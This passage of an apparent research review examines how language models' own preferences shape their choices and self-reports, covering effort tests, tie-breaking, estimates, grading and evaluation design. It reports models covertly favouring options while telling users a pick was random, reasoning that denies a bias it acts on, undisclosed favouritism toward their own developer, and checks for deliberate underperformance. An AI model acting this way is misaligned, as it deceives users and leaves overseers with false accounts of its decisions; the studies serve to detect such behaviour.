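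Zhou and Ackerman ran a stronger test of effort. They first found rankings that predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices, then tested whether a preferred outcome would make a model do better work.

Each model wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts for each pair of entries were identical, except that one offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided. There were 8,400 pairs in total, 75 for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome.

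The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman compared other prompts in the same way:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
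| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The first comparison would be hard to interpret without the last three. The preferred outcome did not produce clearly better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but this could have been because the judges couldn't tell good work from bad or because the models couldn't vary the quality of their work. The plea for effort rules out both explanations, since it produced clearly better work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

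*Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the same experiments, explains why the researchers didn't use standard tests of science, maths and coding. A strongly worded prompt to try hard hadn't raised the models' scores on three such tests, apparently because the models were already doing their best. A preferred outcome could hardly have raised the scores either, so finding no effect would have meant little.

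The models also appear to have taken the sentence about the sponsor into account, because harmful outcomes stated in the same place in the prompt, such as funding research into bioweapons, made the work worse even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The models could have done better work, since the plea for effort produced clearly better entries than the ordinary prompt. Entries written for a preferred outcome were no better than those from the ordinary prompt. Larger gaps in preference didn't produce larger gaps in quality, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

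Preferences could still have a small effect, up to about a seventh of the effect of the plea for effort. The top of the interval, 53.6 percent, is 3.6 points above chance, while the plea moved the result by 26.8 points. The plea was an instruction rather than an incentive, so its effect shows that the models can write better when a user tells them to, but not that any reward would motivate them.

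Tests with harmful outcomes come closest to showing that a consequence can change the quality of a model's work. Safety training probably explains much of this effect, because models learn to resist harmful requests. They may react the same way in milder cases. *Do LLMs have desires* found that preferred outcomes won more often at the largest gaps in preference, but only for political policies. This was apparently because the models did worse work for policies they ranked near the bottom. A model might therefore do worse work for a cause it rejects without trying harder for one it favours.

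The experiment didn't include the newest frontier models, and most comparisons used models that answered without reasoning first. On the essay task, letting them reason made no difference.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That conclusion is reasonable for the effort a model makes, since a model that values lives differently by nationality doesn't seem to write a worse grant proposal when the money would save people whose lives it values less. But a model that allocates scarce resources can do harm without any extra effort, because it takes no more work to choose one patient than another.

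### A tie-breaker with favourites

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to name one of two options. They define value leakage as a model's own values influencing its answer against the user's wishes, and call it covert if the model doesn't disclose the influence.

The researchers listed 100 legal things that a group of friends might do on a weekend in Los Angeles, from a hike to a hunting trip. Each model rated every activity 20 times on a scale from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a user explained that the friends couldn't agree on which of two activities to do and asked the model to pick one completely at random. The researchers repeated this with 10,000 pairs. In some versions, the model had a tool it could use to choose randomly, either a clock that returned the time to a millionth of a second or a simulated coin.

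An unbiased tie-breaker would choose every activity about half the time. The table shows the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model chose it:

| Model (reasoning setting) | No tool | Clock | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (extra high) | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (extra high) | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

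Without a tool, all four models favoured activities they had rated higher. When they had the coin, none of the correlations between ratings and choices was clearly different from zero. At their highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias even without a tool.

The clock should have worked as well as the coin, because a model can decide in advance that an even last digit means the first option. But models often looked at the time before choosing the rule. Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it decided that an even number meant the mountain. In another, where that rule would have led to the nightclub, it used a different rule and picked the mountain again. This is harder to do with a coin, since heads naturally goes with the first option.

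The correlation of 0.82 shows that GPT-5.5's choices followed its ratings closely, but it may have chosen some activities only slightly more often than others. Each activity appeared in about 200 pairs, so chance alone would scatter the selection rates by about 3.5 percentage points. If the underlying rates followed the ratings perfectly, a standard deviation of only about five points in those rates would produce a correlation of 0.82.

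The models rarely disclosed the bias. In their reasoning, they usually described the pick as random, or as close to random as a language model could get. Their replies to the user almost never admitted a preference. Betley and colleagues also found many cases where a model deliberately chose an option in its reasoning and then told the user the pick was random.

White Circle found the same kind of mismatch between what models said and what they did when models claimed to choose people at random. In the activities test, though, the models' explicit ratings did predict their choices. A model's answers to "How much do you like each of these?" were more informative than its claim to have no favourite.

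### Whose preference is it?

The ratings might reflect what a model thinks is good for the friends. It would then be looking after them, though still not doing what they asked. To check, Betley and colleagues also had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. The two sets of ratings were closely related, so they calculated how well each set predicted the choices after controlling for the other.

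Without a tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro's picks had a remaining correlation of 0.39 with the model's own preference and 0.03 with the user's welfare. Claude Opus 4.7 was similar, at 0.44 and 0.08. Both factors predicted GPT-5.5's picks, at 0.49 and 0.40, while welfare was the better predictor for Claude Opus 4.8, at 0.35 against 0.14 for preference. Concern for the user is therefore a good explanation for Claude Opus 4.8's picks and part of the explanation for GPT-5.5's, but it does not justify the claim that the pick was random.

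In another test, the donation bet, it is harder to tell whose preference a model serves. A user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of some quantity, such as the total number of spots on the world's giraffes. The prompt also mentions a bet in which the user and a friend will give money to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In half the prompts, the two causes are swapped. The threshold is the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimate should fall on the side that sends money to the good cause half the time.

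If a model's estimates trigger the good donation with probability *p*, the share of biased answers is 2(*p* − 0.5). This share was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because about 90 percent of their estimates triggered the good donation. For GPT-5.6, 58 percent of estimates did, so the share was 0.16.

Whether the models disclosed this depended on the developer. Gemini and Qwen models often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause. Claude models tended to insist that they were ignoring the bet while revising their estimates until they reached the side of the threshold that favored the good cause. No single answer can be proved biased, so Betley and colleagues attributed as much of the bias as possible to answers that admitted it. For example, if 80 percent of answers must be biased and 30 percent land on the favored side and admit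 the bias, at least 50 percent are biased without admitting it. Even by this generous count, a large share of the bias in Claude models came from answers whose reasoning denied it. Most models' final replies did not mention the bias.

Critics object that the user's preferred answer is obvious, because nobody wants to donate to a bad cause, and that a guess about giraffe spots can change a lot without becoming a lie. They argue that the model is accommodating the user and that its own values may play no part. The researchers reply that the user explicitly asks for the most accurate estimate, and that the prompts in their other tests don't reveal which outcome the user would prefer.

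In another version, the estimate only decided whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models still favoured the user, but less strongly than they had favoured the good cause. The bias was also at or near its highest in a version that involved no charity, where the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked. Both results suggest that accommodating the user explains part of the bias. The donation bet is therefore good evidence that unwanted considerations can bias an estimate, but weaker evidence about the model's own values.

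### Grades and career advice

The activities test and a grading test both avoid this objection. Betley and colleagues gave two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a file with four answers to each of ten questions and asked them to pick the best answer to each. A single model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. An unbiased grader would choose the answer attributed to each model 25 percent of the time.

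Claude Code and Codex both favoured answers labelled with the names of more capable models. They also somewhat favoured their own developers. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37 percent of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26 percent, while Codex treated the two labels equally. On general questions, each agent preferred its own company's label. A judge model read the messages that these two agents and a third grader based on Qwen wrote for the user in 1,500 runs, and found none that said the labels had played a role.

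Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. As with the hospital records, removing the information was more reliable than asking for fairness.

A test of career advice found a subtler bias. The user had an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. According to one well-known paper, employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, an idea that makes a dull offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50 percent of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 percent when the user already worked there. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55 percent of replies in the first case and 6 percent in the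 second. Most other models mentioned a possible conflict in less than 1 percent of replies.

The evidence of favouritism is weaker in a test where the user asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop and mentions a possible investment in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. A critic who reanalysed the published answers found that this gap varied about fivefold across the question's three wordings, which are too few to show that the gap would hold for others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has no stake in Anthropic's reputation, also gave its lowest estimate for Anthropic, so some of the gap may come from beliefs about the companies that different models share. The researchers answer that the user's investment has no bearing on the literal question, and that their less ambiguous tests also show a bias towards Anthropic. The career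 test supports them, since the user there doesn't ask for a forecast about any company.

### Persistence with a payment

In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that a model's preferences could affect its effort. A user asked the model to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, but the payment tool always returned an error. The researchers counted how many times the model tried before it stopped, with 50 runs for each recipient. In separate conversations, the model rated how much it would like a donation to go to each recipient.

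The models tended to try more often for recipients they preferred. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, the last two could plausibly be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were most persistent when they could choose the recipient. In 68 percent of those runs, Gemini continued until the researchers stopped it, after about 149 attempts.

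These figures leave out refusals, which were also uneven. GPT-5.5 refused all 50 requests to pay the Democratic National Committee and 47 of 50 to pay the Trump campaign, but only 16 of 50 to pay the Chinese Communist Party. A consistently applied rule against political payments would not produce that pattern.

### Where preferences show

These results are consistent if preferences matter most when a model has to make a definite choice and little else determines its answer. Suppose a preference adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the favoured option. When two activities are equally suitable, the chance of picking the favourite rises from 50 to 62 percent. When the favoured option is the correct answer to a factual question that the model would otherwise get right 98.2 percent of the time, accuracy rises to only 98.9 percent.

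This may explain the tiny effects on BoolQ. If a model is certain about nine questions in ten, an overall difference of 0.6 points could mean a difference of six points on the rest. The researchers could check this by sorting the questions by how often the model answers them correctly when the prompt names no recipient. If the effect is concentrated in the questions the model is unsure about, the same preferences that shape its advice are probably causing it.

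Essays need a different explanation, because their quality could have changed a lot. A writer working for a sponsor never has to choose between the preferred cause and another one. The decision to retry a failed payment is more like the tie-breaker, because after every error the model must either continue or stop, and one more attempt takes almost no effort. Betley and colleagues looked for signs that models' values led them to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities and found none in current models, which also fits this account.

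However, models don't always follow their earlier preferences, even when they can choose freely. The models that Abels and colleagues tested could share as much as they liked in the last round of each game, but their earlier choices about dividing money predicted their behaviour poorly. The mismatch was most consistent for the models' own earnings, while the effects on the partner and the environment varied by game and model. A preference seems to carry over best when the new choice closely resembles the one that revealed it, as with the two questions about donations.

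Larger experiments could overturn this account. A researcher would need about 39,000 independent attempts for each group of recipients, roughly 30 times as many as on GAIA, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference on tasks that a model solves half the time. A clear effect in such a test, or in a repeat of the writing competition with the newest models, would show that preferences affect the quality of work.

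Researchers could also change the model's internal activity directly. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a pattern of activity in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that tracks which of two tasks the model will choose, even as its preferences shift from one prompt to another. If strengthening that pattern while a model writes an essay made the essay better, that would suggest that preferences and effort are connected, and that the sponsor's promises failed because they were a weak incentive.

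The other half of the account, that models' own preferences influence open choices, also needs a harder test. Researchers could run the donation bet with a user who wants the money to go to a cause that the model rates poorly but wouldn't refuse to support, such as a lobby group for factory farms. If the model's estimates moved towards the user's cause, that would suggest it was trying to please the user, while a move away would be much stronger evidence that its own preferences were responsible.

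## Can a model report the weights behind its own decisions?

A model may be unable to say how much weight it gives to each consideration, even when a preference clearly shapes its choices. Medical diagnosis, for example, requires weighing the harm of missing an illness against the harm of a false alarm. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models to put numbers on that trade-off, then inferred the numbers from the models' diagnoses. The stated and inferred numbers often differed, though how the researchers asked may explain some of the difference.

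### From diagnoses to costs

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models read short descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or a fever, and of infants who might have colic.

For each patient, the researchers first asked the model for the probability of the illness. They then asked separately whether it could decide if the patient had the illness, and what it would answer if it had to decide. A model could therefore diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. Finally, the researchers looked for the weights that best explained all of a model's decisions.

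The researchers needed the model's probabilities because different weights on the possible errors can lead to the same decision. A model may diagnose diabetes because it gives heavy weight to missing a case, or because it assigns a high probability to the patient having the disease.

The cost of a decision is

cost = c_FP × [diagnosed but healthy] + c_FN × [ruled out but ill] + c_D × [deferred]

Each bracket equals 1 if the description inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. The constants c_FP, c_FN and c_D are the penalties for a false positive, a false negative (a missed illness) and a deferral. If the probability of illness is p, the expected penalty is (1 − p) × c_FP for diagnosing illness, p × c_FN for ruling it out and c_D for deferring.

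If we ignore deferral and a missed illness is r times as bad as a false positive, diagnosing is the better decision when the probability of illness, p, is above 1/(1 + r). A model that states a ratio of 10 to 1 should therefore diagnose when p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If its decisions imply a ratio of 2 to 1, it diagnoses only when p is above 1/3, or about 33 percent. A hospital that relied on the stated ratio would expect the model to diagnose a patient with a 20 percent chance of being ill, but the model would rule the illness out.

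If a model can defer, it should do so when the probability of illness falls in a middle range. With penalties of 1 for a false positive, 2 for a missed illness and 0.2 for a deferral, it should rule out the illness below 10 percent, diagnose it above 80 percent and defer in between. If the penalty for deferring is only 0.01, the range runs from 0.5 to 99 percent and includes almost every patient.

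Models don't follow such thresholds exactly, so Yamin and colleagues assumed that cheaper decisions are only more likely:

P(decision) = e^(−its expected cost) / (sum of e^(−expected cost) over the three decisions)

For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with costs in place of scores. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, because high costs and consistent decisions are indistinguishable with this method.

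### Stated costs against fitted costs

To compare the two sets of costs, Yamin and colleagues worked out which decision each set made cheapest for every patient, using the model's own probability. They then counted how often the model had made that decision:

| Model | Stated costs for the illness | Stated costs for the individual patient | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
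| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

Every model stated a higher weight for missed illness, relative to false positives, than its decisions implied. Asking about an individual patient slightly improved two models' answers and made DeepSeek-R1's worse. Even the weights fitted to Llama 4 Scout's decisions explained them poorly, so the small gap between its stated and fitted weights isn't a sign of good self-knowledge.

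The largest gap was for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, where the stated costs matched none of its decisions and the fitted costs matched 98.6 percent. A habit of deferring could produce this result, and Yamin and colleagues found that some models almost always deferred in some settings. If a model defers for every patient, a deferral cost near zero will fit its decisions almost perfectly. But if it states costs of 1 for a false positive, 10 for a missed illness and 1 for a deferral, deferring never has a lower expected cost than diagnosing, so its stated costs predict none of its decisions. The model could still be right about how it weighs a missed illness against a false positive.

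Both versions of GPT-5 did state a higher relative cost of deferral than their decisions implied, but the two questions treated deferral differently. For the question about costs, the model had to help design a clinical system in which deferring meant further testing, and state what the costs "should be". For the question about the patient, it only had to state whether it could decide. A model might answer that a hospital shouldn't send everyone for more tests and still reasonably answer that it can't diagnose diabetes from a few facts about someone's health and habits.

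The sample reply in the prompt may also have encouraged deferral. In the ordinary decision prompt, it showed the model saying that it could not decide. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the prompt, they also changed the sample reply to say that the model could decide. The models then deferred less, and the share of decisions that fitted costs could explain rose to between 85 and 100 percent. They conclude that stating the uncertainty explicitly changes a model's effective preferences, but the new sample reply could also have made the models more decisive. Using the same sample reply in both prompts would show how much it mattered.

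### Scoring the fit on the same cases

The fitted costs had another advantage, because Yamin and colleagues scored them on the same decisions they had used to fit them. Overfitting alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5's 58-point gap with minimal reasoning, since three numbers are too few to fit a large set of patients case by case. But the fitted costs already reflected the model's tendency to defer under that particular prompt, whereas the stated costs had to predict the decisions without using any of them.

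A fairer test would fit the costs on half the patients and score both sets of costs on the other half. It should also score a rule that always predicts the model's most common decision. If a model defers for 80 percent of patients, that rule will match 80 percent of the model's decisions without using any costs.

In three of the 16 combinations of model and illness, the costs that the model stated for the illness matched more decisions than the fitted costs did. This can happen because the fitting procedure maximizes the probability of the whole set of decisions, not the number of exact matches.

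The fitted costs also depend on the probabilities the models reported. Yamin and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by adding noise that moved the probabilities by about 10 percent on average. The typical cost ratio from the ordinary prompt changed by no more than 2.5 percent. Averaging five reports of each probability changed the ratios by less than 2 percent. Neither test rules out a consistent error. If a model starts to diagnose at a reported probability of 33 percent but acts as though the probability were half that, its true cost ratio is 5 to 1, not the fitted 2 to 1.

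### Giving a model new costs

A hospital might not need a model to report its costs accurately if it could tell the model which costs to use. Yamin and colleagues put a set of costs in the prompt and fitted new costs to the resulting decisions. They measured progress in doublings, so a model that moves from a ratio of 2:1 to 4:1 is halfway to a target of 8:1.

The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target more often than any other model, though its ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 tended to fall short, and its ratios moved in the wrong direction in 25 percent of settings. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

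These experiments also come closest to testing the original fitted costs on new decisions. Yamin and colleagues used those costs to predict how much each new prompt would reduce the cost of a model's mistakes. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56 when the prompt supplied new costs and −0.26 when it supplied the correct probability of illness. The original costs were therefore somewhat useful for predicting how a model would respond to new priorities, but not how it would respond to better information. The correlations rose to 0.91 and 0.75 when the researchers used costs fitted after the new prompt, but those costs came from the same decisions whose effects they were used to predict.

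If a model's probabilities are reliable, it is simpler for a hospital to ask the model only for the probability and let ordinary software apply the 9 percent threshold.

### Naming the decisive attribute

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested their fitted weights on new cases. They also asked models to name the one attribute that mattered most in a decision, which is easier than reporting a set of weights.

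Each problem offered two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The drugs, for example, differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. Neither option was better on every attribute. Four small models, each run with and without extended reasoning, picked an option and named the most important attribute in the same reply.

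Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, then tested the weights on another 100. The formula was

log-odds of choosing option A = β₀ + Σ βₖdₖ

where dₖ is how many levels better A is on attribute k, and βₖ is that attribute's weight. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is its *driver*. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.0 and safety a weight of 0.8. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.0 and safety 1.6. Safety is the driver here even though the model gives efficacy more weight in general, so "I care most about efficacy" would be true of the model but wrong about this decision.

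The weights predicted 80.4 percent of choices on the new problems. Treating all four attributes as equally important was 11 percent less accurate, so the models did give some attributes more weight than others. But the attribute a model named matched the one driving its choices only 61.0 percent of the time.

Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions were similar. The named attribute differed from the driver 42 percent of the time in the quarter of cases where those contributions were most alike, compared with 11 percent where the leading attribute was furthest ahead. This fits the earlier finding that stated rankings predicted choices better once models could call two values equal. In both experiments, models reported strong preferences more accurately than weak ones.

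The models were also inconsistent in which attribute they named. Two replies to the same problem, sometimes with the options or attributes in a different order, named the same attribute only 62.4 percent of the time. Guessing one attribute for each problem, however well chosen, could therefore have matched only about 80 percent of the replies, so 61 percent is a better result than it first appears.

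Freedman and Toni then took the 314 cases where the named attribute and the driver differed, and tested which mattered by removing each separately. Removing the driver changed the model's choice in 59.2 percent of these cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0 percent. The fitted weights were therefore the better guide to what decided the choice, but the named attribute often mattered too. The models almost never named a deliberately irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

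Reasoning seems to help models report what drives their decisions. In GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-14B, it raised the match between the attribute the model named and the one that drove its decisions, for drugs, policies and software. It lowered the match in Ministral-3-14B, but the reasoning version of that model was trained separately.

In a fresh conversation, the researchers also asked the models to score how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1. Adding up the scores for and against each option gave the same choice as the fitted weights 76.7 percent of the time. These stated weights look far more useful than the stated costs of diagnosis. But the task was easier because the models saw both options as they scored the attributes and couldn't defer, and because even equal weights give the right answer in many problems.

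### Conditions for an accurate self-report

How accurately a model describes itself may depend on the setting. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) compared self-reports with behaviour in 11 models while varying the questionnaire and the conversation in which it appeared.

One questionnaire measured the Big Five, broad personality traits such as agreeableness and openness. The other followed the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which holds that people's intentions about a specific act help predict whether they do it. That questionnaire's items named the act and the setting, such as flipping cards carefully in a particular game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while the correlation for broad traits rarely exceeds 0.20.

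Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model in 54 settings that differed in temperature, random seed, system prompt and the version of the questionnaire. They then correlated the model's self-reports with its behaviour across those settings. The table shows the results for the specific questions, along with how well the behaviour in one conversation matched the behaviour in another:

| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
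|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to someone else's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Making stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The Big Five predicted none of these behaviours, even in the same conversation. Excluding the stereotype test, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well for models as they do for people. In that test, the models made more stereotyped associations in the settings where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias.

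When a model's self-reports match its behaviour in the same conversation, the questionnaire may have influenced the behaviour. One version of the sycophancy questionnaire described relying on one's own judgment, and the other described deferring when uncertain. Reading about a policy can prompt a model to follow it. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation, the models' self-reports stayed fairly stable, but their tendency to give in changed completely. Testing only within a single conversation would therefore have made the models' reports about sycophancy look much more reliable than they were.

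When the researchers combined all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between their self-reports and their decisions across separate conversations. Giving a model a persona, such as a character with a particular job and personality, didn't restore the correlation in any of the others, but it usually made self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next. A company that gives its model a strong persona may therefore get a confident, stable self-description that doesn't predict what the model does.

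A correlation across settings can measure the accuracy of self-reports only if the behaviour varies. If a model always says it will resist pressure and always does, its self-report is perfectly accurate, but there is no variation to correlate. Kocielnik and colleagues also note that differences between models' self-reports did track differences in their behaviour, so a low correlation within one model doesn't mean its self-reports are useless for choosing between models.

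The experiments suggest that a self-report is most likely to predict behaviour when the question names the behaviour and the behaviour is stable. A self-report that is still visible in the conversation can also predict behaviour, partly because the report influences what the model does. These conditions help explain why other comparisons of what models say and what they choose have reached such different results.

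### Broad values and particular choices

Questions about broad values meet the first condition least well. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard 40-item questionnaire about ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence. The models then answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on requests for advice on Reddit, with each option written to express a different value. The correlation between the models' values on the questionnaire and in their choices was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who completed the questionnaire and a sample of the multiple-choice questions.

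Each correlation is calculated from only ten values. With ten values, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.79, so these data aren't enough to conclude that models are less consistent than people. Testing ten models doesn't narrow the interval much, because they made almost identical choices.

The choices may also be weak evidence of values. In one scenario, a separated parent is upset that their former partner plans to introduce their young son to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. The options include insisting on a say in all future plans and proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. A model may pick the meeting only because it is better advice. The average choices of people and models had a correlation of 0.99, as one would expect if some options were plainly more sensible than others.

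Gu and colleagues left a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, out of their comparison of general principles with choices in particular scenarios. The comparison requires a stated principle, and about 84 percent of Claude's answers to the general questions were neutral. Claude, the model with the most neutral stated views, did pick sides in the scenarios, but they couldn't measure the gap between those views and its choices.

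In one scenario about choosing a partner, GPT-4.1 picked the more attractive candidate when answering as "Peter" but the better-paid one when answering as "Kate". Only the name had changed, and Kate had the same looks and income as Peter. The model explained Kate's choice by saying that she and the candidate were compatible, and didn't mention gender. This is a single example, but it shows that a plausible explanation can omit the deciding factor.

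### Values in a named setting

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked more specifically about each value in a particular country and area of life, such as social power in health care in Nigeria. Seven models said whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 such settings. The models then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it.

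Shen and colleagues report agreement as an F1 score, which ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o mini, and they conclude that models' stated values align poorly with their actions. But the raw mismatch rate was only 14 to 19 percent. The two figures are compatible because the F1 score ignores the most common kind of match. Suppose a model endorses a value and acts on it in 75 of 100 cases, rejects a value and acts against it in 10, and is inconsistent in 15. Its words and actions match 85 percent of the time, but its score is

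F1 = (2 × 10) / (2 × 10 + 15) = 0.57

The 75 cases in which the model endorsed the value both times don't count toward the score. Because models endorse most of these values, this excludes most of their consistent answers.

GPT-4o mini's mismatches and F1 score imply that it chose the action against a value about half the time after rejecting that value and about 7 percent of the time after endorsing it. Its stated views therefore helped predict its choices, but its rejections were much less reliable than its endorsements. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the action that expressed the value roughly 97 percent of the time, whether it had endorsed or rejected the value.

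Some mismatches may come from the actions themselves. One action meant to express "social power" was making decisions for a team, delegating tasks well and keeping everyone on schedule. A model can reject power over other people and still consider this good management.

### Asking about the same comparison

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) has the closest match between question and behaviour in this group. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or event, such as two different nationalities. The two facts came from different sources, such as a newspaper and a private individual. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability that the model would choose each fact. For example, a model that gives the first fact a probability of 50 percent without sources and 65 percent with them has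 shifted 15 points towards the first source.

Most models trusted governments most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. To get a stated view, Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source type, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one in the model's behaviour, but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. For example, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B trusted facts from younger people more, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

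The models' preferences didn't depend on being forced to choose. When Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" as an option, 11 of the 13 models still ranked the four main types of source in the same order. Most models chose the new option less than half the time, even though they had too little information to settle the conflict.

The kidney experiments fit the same pattern, because the models' views on whether a past habit should count predicted their allocations better than their views on who was to blame. The diagnosis results are harder to explain. Yamin and colleagues asked about the right illness, and even the right patient, but the models' ratings of how bad each error would be still predicted their decisions poorly. Apart from the differences in wording, the models had to report the size of a preference as well as its direction, and they tended to overstate the size in the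 experiments on both sources and diagnoses. If a model rates a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the rating may be right about which is worse but still be a poor guide to whether the model will diagnose a patient with a 20 percent chance of being ill.

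## How should an evaluation test a neutral answer?

Suppose a health ministry plans to let a model allocate vaccines, and the model says that East and West have an equal claim. The ministry needs to decide what that answer means before it measures any allocation. Otherwise it could make the answer fit almost any result, by reading "equal" as indifference about who gets more if the split is uneven and as a norm of equal shares if the split is even.

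### A test in six steps

1. Ask the model which district has the better claim to a dose, and allow "equal" and "it depends" as answers. Name the decision and the setting, and use several wordings.
2. Ask a follow-up question to find out whether the model is indifferent, holds a norm of equal claims or is abstaining. For example, ask whether an official may send a single dose to East without a draw. An indifferent model can say yes, a model that holds the claims equal should want a draw, and an abstaining model will probably decline again. If the answer is "it depends", supply the missing fact and repeat the question.
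3. Write down the allocation that the answer predicts, and how large a departure will count against it.
4. Run the allocations on matched pairs in which the districts swap incomes, in both option orders and several wordings. Run each version with a lottery option and again without one. Include some tasks with 100 doses to divide.
5. Repeat the allocations at more than one grade of consequence, such as a story, advice to an official and a stock-control task in which the model dispatches the doses itself.
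6. Add a control with a clear right answer, such as a pair in which a dose would prevent twice as many deaths in West. If the model ignores that difference, an even split elsewhere is poor evidence of neutrality.

An evaluation should ask for the model's views in one conversation and have it allocate resources in another. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend this separation for any safety test meant to predict behaviour in deployment, because a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to adopt it.

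If the model says that the claims are equal, the evaluator should predict that it will split 100 doses evenly between the two districts and use a lottery for a single dose. If the model uses the lottery whenever it can, but sends 57 percent of single doses to East when it can't, it has followed its norm where the rules allowed, and a tool that draws at random may be enough to correct the imbalance. If the model abstained, the evaluator should report any uneven allocation as a lean, not a say-do gap.

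### Equal treatment over a series of choices

Isolated choices can make an allocator that cares about equality look biased. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows this with a model of a person who judges a whole decision rule, meaning one policy covering every possible case.

Suppose one dose arrives on Monday and another on Tuesday, and an allocator wants each of two districts to get one. If asked only about Monday's dose, the allocator can't use equality to choose between the districts, because the right answer depends on where Tuesday's dose goes. If it also slightly prefers East, its isolated choices will reflect only that preference. An observer who fits scores to those choices will predict that East gets both doses, even though the allocator mainly wants to give one to each district. Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this, no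 number of isolated comparisons can reveal how much weight the allocator gives to equality.

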